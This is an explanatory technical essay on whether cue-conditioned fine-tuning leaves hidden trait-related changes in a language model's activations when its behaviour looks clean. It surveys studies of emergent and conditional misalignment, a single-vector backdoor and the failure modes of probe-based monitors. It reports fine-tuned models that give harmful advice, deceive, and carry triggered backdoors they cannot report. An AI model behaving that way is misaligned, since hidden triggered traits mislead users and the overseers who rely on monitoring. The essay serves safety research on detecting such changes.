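# Internal changes from cue-conditioned fine-tuning that do not show in uncued behavior

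## What it means for a trained trait to leak inside a model but not into its behavior

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations. This adjusts the network's weights so that answers like those in the examples become more probable. Fine-tuning can give a model a trait, such as a tone of voice or a habit of giving harmful advice. It can also tie that trait to a cue, a feature of the prompt that accompanied the trait in the training examples. The model then shows the trait when the cue is present and otherwise answers much as it did before fine-tuning. It remains unclear whether fine-tuning still changes the model's internal computation when the cue is absent, in ways that don't show in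 the text.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. On a set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways nobody had asked for. A control model fine-tuned on secure code for the same requests showed none of this behavior.

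The same researchers then trained a model to write insecure code when the user's message contained a particular trigger string, and secure code otherwise. Without the trigger, this model gave aligned answers about 99.9% of the time. With it, the model was misaligned more often than the one that had learned insecure code with no trigger. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the design with 6,000 triggered insecure examples and 6,000 untriggered secure ones, and found the same difference between triggered and untriggered behavior.

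A model can behave well without the cue even when its training has no examples like the secure ones, which taught the model directly what to do when the string was missing. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models only on bad medical advice, with an instruction in every user message to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. With that instruction, Qwen 2.5 14B gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 13.0% and Gemma 3 12B 12.2%. Without it, the rates were 0.0%, 0.2% and 1.0%. Adding harmless medical examples to the training hardly changed this result. The paper is a single-author preprint on fairly small models, but the gap is large and appears in all three model families.

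### Prompts, activations and traits

A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of a conversation to set the model's role or rules, such as "You are a helpful assistant." It makes a convenient cue because a developer can attach it to every training example and drop it afterwards.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay fixed while it processes prompts. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights as it processes a prompt, so they vary across prompts and tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one long vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the model turns the final version into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often represent a trait as a trait direction, which is a direction the vector moves in as the model expresses the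 trait more strongly.

Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it with various synthetic datasets, through reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models that had never had safety training. OpenAI, which published that work, gives the example of a GPT-4o model that was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice and then suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting as ways to make money. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the title term for harmful behavior that appears only on prompts that share features with the training data. They note that even the original insecure-code model, which had no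 trigger, was partly conditional, since its misalignment rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt evoked programming.

Inoculation prompting is a remedy for unwanted traits. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that calls for the trait, then removes the prompt at deployment. In an example from Tan and colleagues, the training answers are all in Spanish and all in capital letters. A model trained on them with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" answers in English once the instruction is removed, often still in capitals. The method deliberately ties a trait to a cue, so inoculated models are useful for studying what such a trait does when its cue is absent.

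### Four combinations of outputs and activations

An uncued prompt is one that does not contain the cue. Behavioral leakage is the appearance of the trait in outputs to uncued prompts. Some of Saxena's other models show it: after training on risky financial advice with the tag instruction, they still gave between 6.25% and 16.25% misaligned answers without the instruction. (Every rate he gives for finance, and for a parallel dataset on extreme sports, is a multiple of 1.25%. That suggests 80 answers per condition and not the 400 that the paper describes, so the exact values deserve some caution.)

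Representational leakage is a trait-related change in activations on uncued prompts, whether or not the outputs change. If h(x) is the original model's residual stream at some layer and token on an uncued prompt x, and h′(x) is the fine-tuned model's at the same layer and token, then the uncued shift is h′(x) − h(x). Only the part of this shift that relates to the trait counts as representational leakage. For example, if the trait is misalignment, fine-tuning on a thousand medical answers may also shift the model towards medical vocabulary or shorter replies, and those changes don't count.

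Outputs and activations often change together. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a test on models fine-tuned on sports and finance data with several variants of inoculation. The experimenters removed the system prompt and measured how far each model's internal state at the start of its answer had drifted along the original model's recklessness direction. Variants that drifted further also tended to leak more into behavior. The rank correlation across six variants ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 over the six pairings of model and task. Each correlation rests on only six points, and 0.49 could easily be chance, but all six are positive, which is some evidence of a link.

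Fine-tuning can also leave both a model's internals and its behavior unchanged. Dubiński and colleagues point out that pure self-distillation, in which a model is fine-tuned on answers it wrote under the same prompt, would produce negligible updates. Each sampled answer y pushes the weights along the gradient of log p(y|x), and the average of those pushes over the model's own answers is Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) = ∇ Σ p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0. The weights, and everything computed from them, therefore stay roughly the same. To avoid this in their own experiments, the researchers discarded every training answer that contained a word beginning with the letter "a".

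Fine-tuning can in principle change a model's outputs without changing its activations. A transformer scores each candidate token by multiplying the final vector h with that token's row u in an output matrix. If fine-tuning alters both, the score changes by u·(h′ − h) + (u′ − u)·h′, and the second term would be present even if the activations had not changed. *A balloon effect* (2026) breaks down this change for models fine-tuned on a trait with a one-word name, such as "chub". The name's changed output row accounted for 7% of the change in score in Qwen and 5% in Llama, while changed activations inside the network accounted for 81% and 89%. If fine-tuning leaves the output stage unchanged, outputs cannot change unless activations do.

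In the remaining case, activations change but outputs do not. The models in *A balloon effect* come close to this. At positions where they write numbers, the first fragment of the trait's name ranked between first and fourth, out of about 150,000 tokens, by how much fine-tuning had raised its score. But a token can still be very unlikely to appear after its score rises. Suppose a digit leads the fragment by 20 units on the logarithmic scale that models use for scores, and fine-tuning raises the fragment's score by 3. The fragment becomes twenty times more probable relative to the digit, but its probability only rises from about one in 500 million to one in 24 million, which is too low for an ordinary test of the model's answers to detect.

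This example also shows that whether outputs count as "unchanged" depends on how finely they are measured. Their exact probabilities almost always change a little, but the text a model writes may not. Safety tests usually add a threshold as well. Saxena's judge is a language model that scores answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. An answer whose alignment score fell from 90 to 50 would therefore not raise the reported rate. Tan and colleagues set the alignment threshold at 50 instead, so the same set of answers could appear unchanged in one paper and show some leakage in the other.

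### What "global" can mean

Researchers sometimes call a trained change global or local, but these terms can mislead because the model uses its changed weights on every prompt. Saxena, for instance, used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to them. He applied it to all the weight matrices in every layer, so the additions affect the processing of every prompt. In terms of weights, even a trait that appears only with one particular instruction is a global change.

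LoRA fine-tuning is almost certain to change a model's activations, even on uncued prompts. A layer that used to compute Wz from its input z now computes Wz + BAz, where A and B are the two thin matrices whose product LoRA adds to W. The extra term vanishes only if BA maps z to zero, and there is no particular reason for that to happen on ordinary text. It is therefore unsurprising to find that a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's on an uncued prompt.

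The prompts on which training changes activations in a trait-related way can differ from those on which it changes outputs. In *A balloon effect*, between 91% and 99% of the change in score came from a part of the late neurons' activation that is the same at every position. The weight change acts there as a constant bias towards the trait's name, but the name can still be missing from most of what the model writes.

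Much of the existing evidence about "global" changes concerns outputs. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation lowers the pressure on training "to globally update the model". To support this, they tracked the probability of certain answers under a neutral system prompt during training. When Spanish was inoculated, capitalized English answers quickly became almost certain, while uncapitalized Spanish answers became slightly more probable and then levelled off. This is good evidence that Spanish did not spread to uncued outputs, but it doesn't show how far the activations moved towards Spanish on the same prompts.

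### Two pictures of a contained trait

When a model shows a trait only with the cue, one possible explanation is that training has built the trait in full and something switches it off when the cue is missing. Dubiński and colleagues take this view when they write that the broad misalignment is still there, "just behind a contextual gate". They base this on the range of misbehavior that appears with the cue. Besides repeating the narrow act they learned, the models give harmful advice, endorse extreme views and deceive on topics that never came up in training, much as an ordinary emergently misaligned model would.

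On the other account, training never built the trait outside the cue. Tan and colleagues' explanation is closer to this one. A training prompt that already asks for the trait makes the training answers less surprising to the model. Less surprising answers produce smaller updates, so there is less pressure on the model's general tendencies to change. The model may then learn a trait tied only to the cue.

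The two groups' views are closer than these images suggest. Dubiński and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning lowers the training loss partly by shifting the model's overall tendencies and partly by teaching it tendencies specific to certain contexts, such as code templates. They also hypothesize that common remedies shrink the overall shift but leave some of the context-specific learning in place. Under their account, a tendency specific to code templates could be a general trait that the model expresses only when it sees those templates, or it could exist only in connection with them. Tan and colleagues accept that inoculated traits may still "leak" into the model.

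Saxena's models give some support to the idea that training never built the trait outside cued contexts. He gave them no uncued examples, so nothing in training rewarded them for holding the trait back. But the original model may already have contained most of what the trait needed. OpenAI reports that a "misaligned persona" feature inside GPT-4o mediates emergent misalignment. If other models have a similar feature from their earlier training, fine-tuning with a cue would only have to connect the cue to it, and the cue would then act as a gate on something already in the model. Saxena treats the mechanism as an open question, to be settled by looking inside the models or intervening on them.

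Outputs cannot show which picture is right, because both predict that the trait will appear with the cue and rarely or never without it. Larger samples do not help. Saxena's Qwen model gave no misaligned answer in 400 tries without the instruction, which makes a true rate above about 0.75% unlikely, but even a true rate of exactly zero would fit either picture. Testing prompts that resemble the cue is of limited help, because both pictures can explain the results. When Saxena reworded the tag instruction, Qwen's misalignment fell from 21.8% to 11.2% for a close paraphrase and 10.0% for a vaguer one. The paraphrases may partly open a gate, or the model may have learned the trait for a range of prompts around the cue, with the paraphrases near the edge of that range.

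A trait-related shift in activations on uncued prompts is evidence that the trained change reaches further than the outputs show. If the model starts to compute the trait on every prompt and later layers cancel it, the shift should be visible in the layers before the cancellation. If training built nothing outside the cue, the model's activations on uncued prompts should resemble those of a model trained on harmless material from the same subject area. But they would look the same if a gate at the very beginning kept the machinery for the trait idle until the cue arrived, so the absence of a shift can't distinguish an early gate from having no such machinery.

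## Measuring an internal shift when the outputs look unchanged

Measuring an uncued shift takes only a simple subtraction, but it rests on several choices, and each of them can change the result.

The prompts should contain neither the cue nor questions about the trait, since such questions could bring out the trait by themselves. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked four small open-weight models during fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data, using 115 neutral prompts on technical, ethical, emotional, casual and adversarial subjects. None of the prompts mentions the traits under study. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses 10,000 samples of text from a pretraining corpus. Chat prompts are closer to how people use the model, but random text is a stricter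 test of how far a change reaches, because most of it has nothing to do with an assistant.

The experimenter then picks a layer. *Narrow Finetuning* uses the middle one, where its researchers expect the richest representations. Nghiem and colleagues added candidate trait directions to the residual stream at various layers and kept a layer where this strongly changed the model's writing without making it incoherent. The safest approach is to choose the layer before looking at the results, as Kaplan (2026) did in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Someone who searches dozens of layers for the largest shift will probably find one that looks impressive by chance.

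Nghiem and colleagues read both models' activations at the last token of the input, just before the models start their answers. At that point, both have processed the same full prompt. Once they start writing, their texts diverge, and a difference in activations may reflect only a difference in wording.

With N prompts x₁ to x_N, and h and h′ again standing for the original and fine-tuned models' activations, the mean activation difference is

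Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h′(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)]

Averaging shifts across prompts cancels differences specific to single prompts and keeps what fine-tuning changed on all of them, but it can also hide a shift that affects only a few. If fine-tuning moves the activations 10 units towards a trait on 2 prompts out of 100 and does not change them on the other 98, the average shift is 0.2. The spread of the individual shifts is therefore worth checking as well as their mean.

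### Relating the difference to a trait

For Llama 3.1 8B, Δ is a list of 4,096 numbers, and researchers can't tell from its magnitude alone how much of the change relates to the trait. They can translate Δ into words to see what it contains. If they are looking for a particular trait, they usually project Δ onto a trait direction, apply a probe, or look for a rise in an SAE latent.

Chen and colleagues published a recipe for trait directions in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits. For each trait they prompted a model with one instruction to show the trait and another to do the reverse, and collected its responses to a set of questions. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then averaged over responses and subtracted:

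v = (mean activation over responses that show the trait) − (mean activation over responses that don't)

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) warns that this difference gives a meaningful direction only if the experimenter filters the responses first. If a model told to be evil often refuses, for example, the "evil" average will consist partly of refusals. In an extreme case, Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any examples when the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, so they had to use a direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model.

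Nghiem and colleagues avoid the problem by reading activations before the model responds. They pair five system prompts that embody a trait, and five that contradict it, with 30 questions, which gives 150 activations on each side. They then divide v by its own length to get a direction d of length 1. The shift along the trait is

s = Δ · d

The shift along d equals the fine-tuned model's average projection onto d minus the original model's. To compare different models, the shift is also divided by the length of the original model's mean activation, which varied about eightyfold across the models studied.

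A projection measures movement along only one axis. If Δ has length 10 and lies at 80 degrees to d, the projection is about 1.7, and at 90 degrees it is zero, however much else has changed. Nghiem and colleagues describe two fine-tuned Llama models that had moved equally far along a single axis that summarized most of the drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The models had different profiles across seven traits, which the single axis reduced to one number.

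A projection can even move in the opposite direction from behavior. In *Does Inoculation Prompting Remove or Mask Emergent Misalignment?*, a student project at MIT, Kosaraju and Muramalla (2025) found that the models whose projections had moved furthest from misalignment also complied most often with harmful requests. This may only mean that an evil persona and a willingness to comply are different traits, but in that case measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

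A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained to recognize a property from activations. Its score for an activation h is w · h + b, where training sets the weights w and the offset b. If fine-tuning shifts the average activation by Δ, the probe's average score changes by w · Δ. This is a projection onto w, so movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, as Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

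A probe gets its direction from training, which picks whatever combination of activations best separates the labelled examples. That combination can include surface features of the text. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. If such a probe's score rose after fine-tuning, the model might only have become more sensitive to alarming words.

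A probe fitted to the original model may also work poorly on the fine-tuned one, though the evidence is mixed. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to the chat and reasoning models that developers had built on those bases. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by less than 0.03 on the main test set.

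In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied 16 public model updates and also found stable rankings, but the level of the scores was much less stable. They set a threshold at which a probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model while keeping the probe and threshold fixed. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts above the threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC changed by less than 0.006. This can happen if an update adds roughly the same amount to every score, which preserves the ranking but moves many more prompts above the threshold.

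The stable rankings don't help much here, because an uncued shift is itself a change in level. If a misalignment probe fires on more uncued prompts after fine-tuning, an ordinary update might have caused the same increase. Refitting the probe on the new model only partly solves this. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the performance of a fixed probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on a coding task, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. But a refitted probe tests whether the activations still carry the property, and they could carry it just as well in a model that has not moved towards the trait.

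A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is an SAE latent, and its value z(h) is the strength with which it contributes to h. The dictionary that Wang and colleagues used has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 can be active at any one token. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, ignored the system message, and averaged each latent over the remaining tokens:

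rise of a latent = mean of z(h′) − mean of z(h)

They then ranked the latents by how much their activations had increased. This revealed a "toxic persona" latent without anyone having to specify a direction for the trait beforehand. A latent's activation may increase alongside a behavior without causing it, so they also added the directions of promising latents to the original model's activations to see whether the model became misaligned.

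Because only 64 latents can be active at once, a latent can strengthen and still register as zero if 64 others remain stronger. Wang and colleagues also trained their dictionary on activations from the GPT-4o base model, so it has no latent specifically for anything new that fine-tuning creates. Such a change will either spread across existing latents or fall into the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce. They expected this to be a minor problem because their fine-tuning was brief. For longer training, they suggest tools such as crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary from both models.

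### Placing a model between two others

Suppose a cue-trained model projects to 4 on a misalignment direction. Without something to compare it with, this number means very little. One solution is to use two other models as the ends of a scale. Let A be an openly misaligned model, trained on the same harmful examples without the cue, let M be the model under test, and let ref be some reference model. If p is each model's average projection onto the same direction, the normalized distance from A is

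R = (p_A − p_M) / (p_A − p_ref)

R is 0 when M is level with A and 1 when M is level with the reference. Rescaling the direction or adding the same constant to every projection leaves R unchanged, which makes results easier to compare across layers and models.

R depends heavily on the choice of reference model. In an invented example, A projects to 10, M to 4 and the original model to 0. With the original model as the reference, R is (10 − 4)/(10 − 0) = 0.6, and M appears to retain 40% of A's misalignment. If the reference is instead a model fine-tuned on harmless answers about the same subject, and that model projects to 5, R is (10 − 4)/(10 − 5) = 1.2. M is then slightly farther from A than the harmless model is, and there is no sign of leftover misalignment on this axis. If the harmless model had projected to 2, R would have been 0.75, and the suspicion of leftover misalignment would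 have remained.

These numbers are realistic. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and measured a power-seeking direction with Nghiem and colleagues' code. Training on correct advice shifted the reading about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content, even though the model trained on correct advice behaved no worse. If the original model is at 0, the correct-advice model is at about 2 and the fully harmful one at about 3. R for the correct-advice model, with the original model as the reference, is then (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or about 0.33. A model trained on no harmful answers would therefore appear to retain two-thirds of the misalignment. Kaplan calls such readings "sensitive but not specific", so he measured the effect of harmful content against the correct-advice model.

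Noise in any of the three projections also affects R. In Kaplan's experiments, two fine-tunes on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift between the correct-advice and harmful models on some traits. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on prompts alone are much too narrow. In the invented example, 20% of the full shift is one unit, so another training run could easily have put M at 5 instead of 4, which would lower R from 1.2 to 1.0.

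The noise is worse when A and the reference are close together, because the denominator is then small. Harmlessness had the smallest full shift of the traits Kaplan measured. When only 7.5% of the training answers were harmful, the measured shift was 23% of the full shift for harmlessness and −1% for power-seeking. Kaplan warns that the harmlessness percentages are the noisiest, and I would not base an argument on that 23%.

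### Controls and the errors they prevent

The harmless reference in these examples is a domain-matched control, a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same subject area. It keeps experimenters from mistaking the effects of the subject matter, the answer format or fine-tuning in general for the trait. A close match makes the control more useful. Kaplan's medical control used correct answers to the same 6,000 questions in the same order. For finance, where only the risky answers were public, he had another model write prudent answers of similar length and tone.

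Nghiem and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama and Gemma on mathematics problems moved the seven trait readings in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but less far. A shift in a "misaligned" direction is therefore weak evidence of misalignment until we know how far harmless training would have moved the same readings.

Comparing a trait direction with a random direction of equal size helps show whether an effect is specific to the trait or would follow from any large disturbance. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically picks up about 1/64 of a shift's length, so a shift of length 10 would have a projection of roughly 0.16. This baseline is easy to exceed, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Tsatsos used a harder test, with 38 directions built in the same way as his safety direction but from labels unrelated to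 safety. In the distilled reasoning models, these had rotated by about as much as the safety direction, so the rotation was not specific to safety. In interventions, if removing a trait direction makes a model behave better, removing a random one of the same size shows how much of the improvement any comparable damage would have produced.

When experimenters restore the cue to see what it brings back, they should give the same prompt to the original model. Suppose the training prompt moves M's projection from 4 to 7. If it also moves the original model's projection from 0 to 3, the prompt's effect accounts for the whole rise, which could otherwise be mistaken for hidden misalignment coming back. The same error can occur with behavior, since a system prompt that asks for malicious answers may get them from a model with no harmful training.

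Differences in response length become a problem when researchers average activations over the tokens of an answer. If one model writes 50 tokens and the other 200, the first model's average covers only early token positions, where activations may differ for reasons unrelated to the trait. Researchers can avoid this by averaging over the same number of tokens in both models, having both models process the same text, or measuring activations at the end of the prompt.

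Finally, a chat template, the code that wraps a conversation in the model's formatting markers, can add text that the experimenter never wrote. The template for Qwen 2.5 inserts a default system prompt when the user supplies none, so a test "without a system prompt" still contains one. If the cue was also a system prompt, the test compares two system prompts rather than a system prompt with none. The simplest precaution is to print the exact tokens that each model receives. Tsatsos avoided templates by giving every model raw text. Shire and Kim changed the input format between the two phases of their study, so they decline to attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

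### How much a clean behavioral test can miss

A claim that activations changed but behavior stayed the same depends as much on the behavioral test as on the activation measurement. If each response independently shows the trait with probability p, the chance that none of n responses shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is about 3/n when n is large. Zero trait responses in 800 samples are therefore consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, nearly 4,000 of a million uncued responses would show the trait.

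Responses usually aren't independent, which raises the bound further. Kaplan asked each of his questions in six paraphrases and found that the correlation between them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. As a rough guide, 800 such responses might be equivalent to only about 270 independent ones, which raises the bound to 1.1%. Many studies of emergent misalignment use just eight questions and sample each of them many times. Repeated sampling gives a precise measure of behavior on those eight questions but much less information about behavior on others. By the same formula, if none of eight randomly chosen questions brings out the trait, up to 31% of similar questions still could.

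Detecting a small increase is harder than bounding a single rate. Kaplan calculates that it takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model to tell a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of that size). He recommends starting with a null test, which means sampling the same model twice and comparing the results. On his self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

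When he finds no change, he also reports how large a change he could have missed. He measures this as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two models. For Llama models fine-tuned on correct advice, he could not rule out a change of 5 percentage points with 30 questions, so he claims only that he detected no change. That wording would probably be more accurate for much of what researchers call "unchanged behavior."

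Output log-probabilities offer a finer test. Instead of waiting for a trait response to turn up, the experimenter writes one down and computes how probable each model makes it. For a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log-probability after prompt x is

log p(y|x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a particular harmful answer from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A sample of 800 responses from the fine-tuned model still has about a 45% chance of not containing that answer. A single pass through each model is enough to measure the increase in the answer's log-probability, which is ln 100, or about 4.6. Tan and colleagues ran this kind of test on capitalized and Spanish answers.

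This method tests only the responses the experimenter wrote down, and a model might express the trait in other words. Fine-tuning on medical advice could also make all confident advice more probable, harmful or not, so the test needs harmless answers in the same style for comparison. *Narrow Finetuning* cites a less restrictive approach by Aranguri and McGrath, who amplify the difference between two models' next-token scores so that rare behaviors appear in ordinary samples. Both approaches require access to the model's output scores but not its activations.

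Behavioral leakage has occurred if trait responses have become more probable on uncued prompts and the harmless comparison answers have not, even if the trait responses are too rare for sampling to detect. The evidence for a purely internal shift is strongest when these probabilities have not changed but the activations have moved further along the trait direction than those of a domain-matched control.

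## How a change can be active on every prompt and visible only with the cue

When a model shows a trait only with its cue, fine-tuning may have changed its internals in one of two ways. In a constant shift, the fine-tuned model adds roughly the same vector to its activations on every prompt, and the prompt determines whether that vector affects the answer. In a gated change, the model adds the vector only when the cue is present.

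One formula covers both. If v is the added vector, the fine-tuned model's activation on a prompt x is

h′(x) = h(x) + g(x)v

A constant shift has g(x) = 1 on every prompt, so the uncued shift is v. A gated change has g(x) close to 1 on cued prompts and close to 0 on all others, so the uncued shift is close to zero. Transformers can easily implement such a gate because their layers contain neurons whose output stays near zero until their input passes a threshold. Fine-tuning could make one of these neurons detect the cue and add v when it fires. A real model might lie in between, with g(x) at 0.2 on uncued prompts, for example.

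### A constant shift whose effect depends on the cue

The same shift can matter on one prompt and not on another, which is easiest to see in log-odds. If a response shows the trait with probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and strongly negative for rare events. In the invented example below, the cue by itself adds 6 to the log-odds, and fine-tuning adds 3 on every prompt.

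| | Uncued prompt | Cued prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −9 (0.01%) | −3 (4.7%) |
| After a shift of +3 | −6 (0.25%) | 0 (50%) |

The shift multiplies the odds of the trait by about 20 in both columns. On uncued prompts, this raises the trait from about one response in 8,000 to one in 400. At that higher rate, a test with 800 samples would still contain no examples of the trait about one time in seven. On cued prompts, the same shift raises the trait from occasional to half of all responses.

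A gated change of +3 would also give 50% with the cue, but it would leave the uncued log-odds at −9. The two fine-tuned models would then differ by 3 units in uncued log-odds but by only about a quarter of a percentage point in samples of uncued text. If v points along a trait direction, the constant shift would also raise the projection equally on cued and uncued prompts.

Real models do seem to add up influences in roughly this way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements typical of, for instance, a psychopathic or narcissistic person. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt that matched the persona. They also added a steering vector, which is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behavior in some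 direction. For N examples and a vector of strength m, they modeled the log-odds of an answer that matches the persona as

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting level, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. For vector strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across five personas. Because the terms add up and probability rises steeply near 50%, a few more examples or a slightly stronger vector could move the model from mostly rejecting a persona to mostly expressing it.

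The fit describes only averages over many prompts, and it fails for very strong vectors. In one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also added their vectors by hand and used examples in the prompt where a cue-trained model would have a cue. Their results make the arithmetic in the table plausible, but they don't show that fine-tuning produces a shift of this kind.

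Simple addition also requires a cue that already favors the trait in the original model. An inoculation prompt that asks for the trait meets this condition, but a random trigger string or a formatting instruction probably doesn't. In Saxena's Qwen model, the odds of a misaligned answer were probably at least about 40 times higher with the tag instruction than without it. If fine-tuning only added a constant shift to the instruction's effect, the instruction alone would have to raise the original model's odds by the same factor. A request to put the answer between two tags is very unlikely to have such a large effect, so in cases like this fine-tuning must have changed what the cue does.

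### One added vector that produces a conditional backdoor

A constant vector can also produce a change that is active on every prompt and visible only with the cue. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied fine-tunes of Google's Gemma 3 12B that generalized in surprising ways. One model learned to pick the riskier of two options in many scenarios that never labeled either option as risky, and could afterwards identify itself as risk-seeking. The researchers could often get the same effect by applying LoRA at a single layer, which let them isolate the vector it added at each token.

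They collected this vector at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. They then compared every pair of these 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. The absolute value of the similarity was almost always close to 1. The LoRA had rank 64, so it could have written in up to 64 independent directions, but it used about one, even on text unrelated to its training.

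This is weaker evidence for a constant shift than it first appears, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length and taking the absolute value removes the sign. If LoRA added v to the training example and only 0.01v to the Trafalgar passage, the similarities would be the same. Wang, Engels and colleagues write that the layer has learned to "(conditionally)" add a vector along one direction. The plot also omits the one task with a backdoor, a behavior that a trigger in the prompt switches on, so it contains no direct evidence about how a cue-trained trait behaves on uncued text.

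Their interventions are more informative. They extracted the shared direction, fixed its length, and added it to the original model in place of the LoRA. In a task where the model had to learn an unnamed mathematical function, this worked about as well as LoRA in the early layers, although it generalized less well and less consistently. They also trained vectors from scratch, which did at least as well as the LoRA fine-tunes on the tasks without a backdoor, so a single fixed vector is enough to produce these behaviors. For the function task and a similar one about cities, however, they added the trained vector only at the code names for the function or city, not at every token.

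For the backdoor task, the model was trained to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. Training could change only one vector, which was added at the last token before the answer on every prompt. The trained model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind, with and without the trigger, so adding the same vector on every prompt produced behavior that depended on the prompt.

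The researchers suggest that this works through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query q from the current token's activation and a key k and a value from each token it can attend to. It then copies in the values, weighted in proportion to e^(q·k). (This leaves out a scaling factor.) Adding v to the last token's activation changes its query to roughly q + Wv, where W is the head's query matrix. The score of each token therefore changes by

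(Wv) · k

Training could find a vector v that makes this term large at the trigger's key and small at every other key. If the trigger's value already points towards risk, the head will then copy risk into the last token.

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, so that a trigger token among them receives 2%. If the added vector raises that token's score by 5, the token's share rises to about 75%. If the prompt has no trigger, no key matches the new part of the query, and the head's attention barely changes.

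To test this explanation, the researchers ran the model with the vector but replaced the last token's queries with the original model's, from a chosen layer through the last. When they replaced the queries in every layer, the backdoor stopped working, so the vector must change what the last token attends to for the backdoor to work. The test doesn't show that the last token attends to the trigger, or that the value stored there points towards risk, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

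In this model the uncued shift is exactly v at the layer where the researchers added it, so the change is as large on uncued prompts as on cued ones. If the query-key account is right, v changes the query and the risky content enters only through attention to the trigger, so v need not point towards risk. A projection onto a risk direction could then be zero on every uncued prompt, even though the backdoor depends on the permanent addition of v. A constant shift of this kind would not be representational leakage.

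The study also shows only that a constant vector *can* produce a backdoor, because the experimenters allowed training to adjust nothing else. Ordinary fine-tuning can change many weights and may produce a gate instead. The backdoor models also failed the test of reporting that they had a backdoor, which was what made the task interesting. Whether trained with a LoRA or a single vector, they did worse on this test than the original model, although earlier work had found some success. The result therefore leaves open whether one vector could also produce a backdoor that the model can report.

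### Changes that appear only with the cue

Most evidence for gated changes comes from comparing cued and uncued prompts in one fine-tuned model. This comparison has a blind spot. Let c be a prompt with the cue and u the same prompt without it. Then

h′(c) − h′(u) = [h(c) − h(u)] + [shift on c − shift on u]

A constant shift adds the same amount to the shift on c and the shift on u, so it cancels when the two are compared. The comparison can show that part of a change depends on the cue, but it cannot detect any part that is always present.

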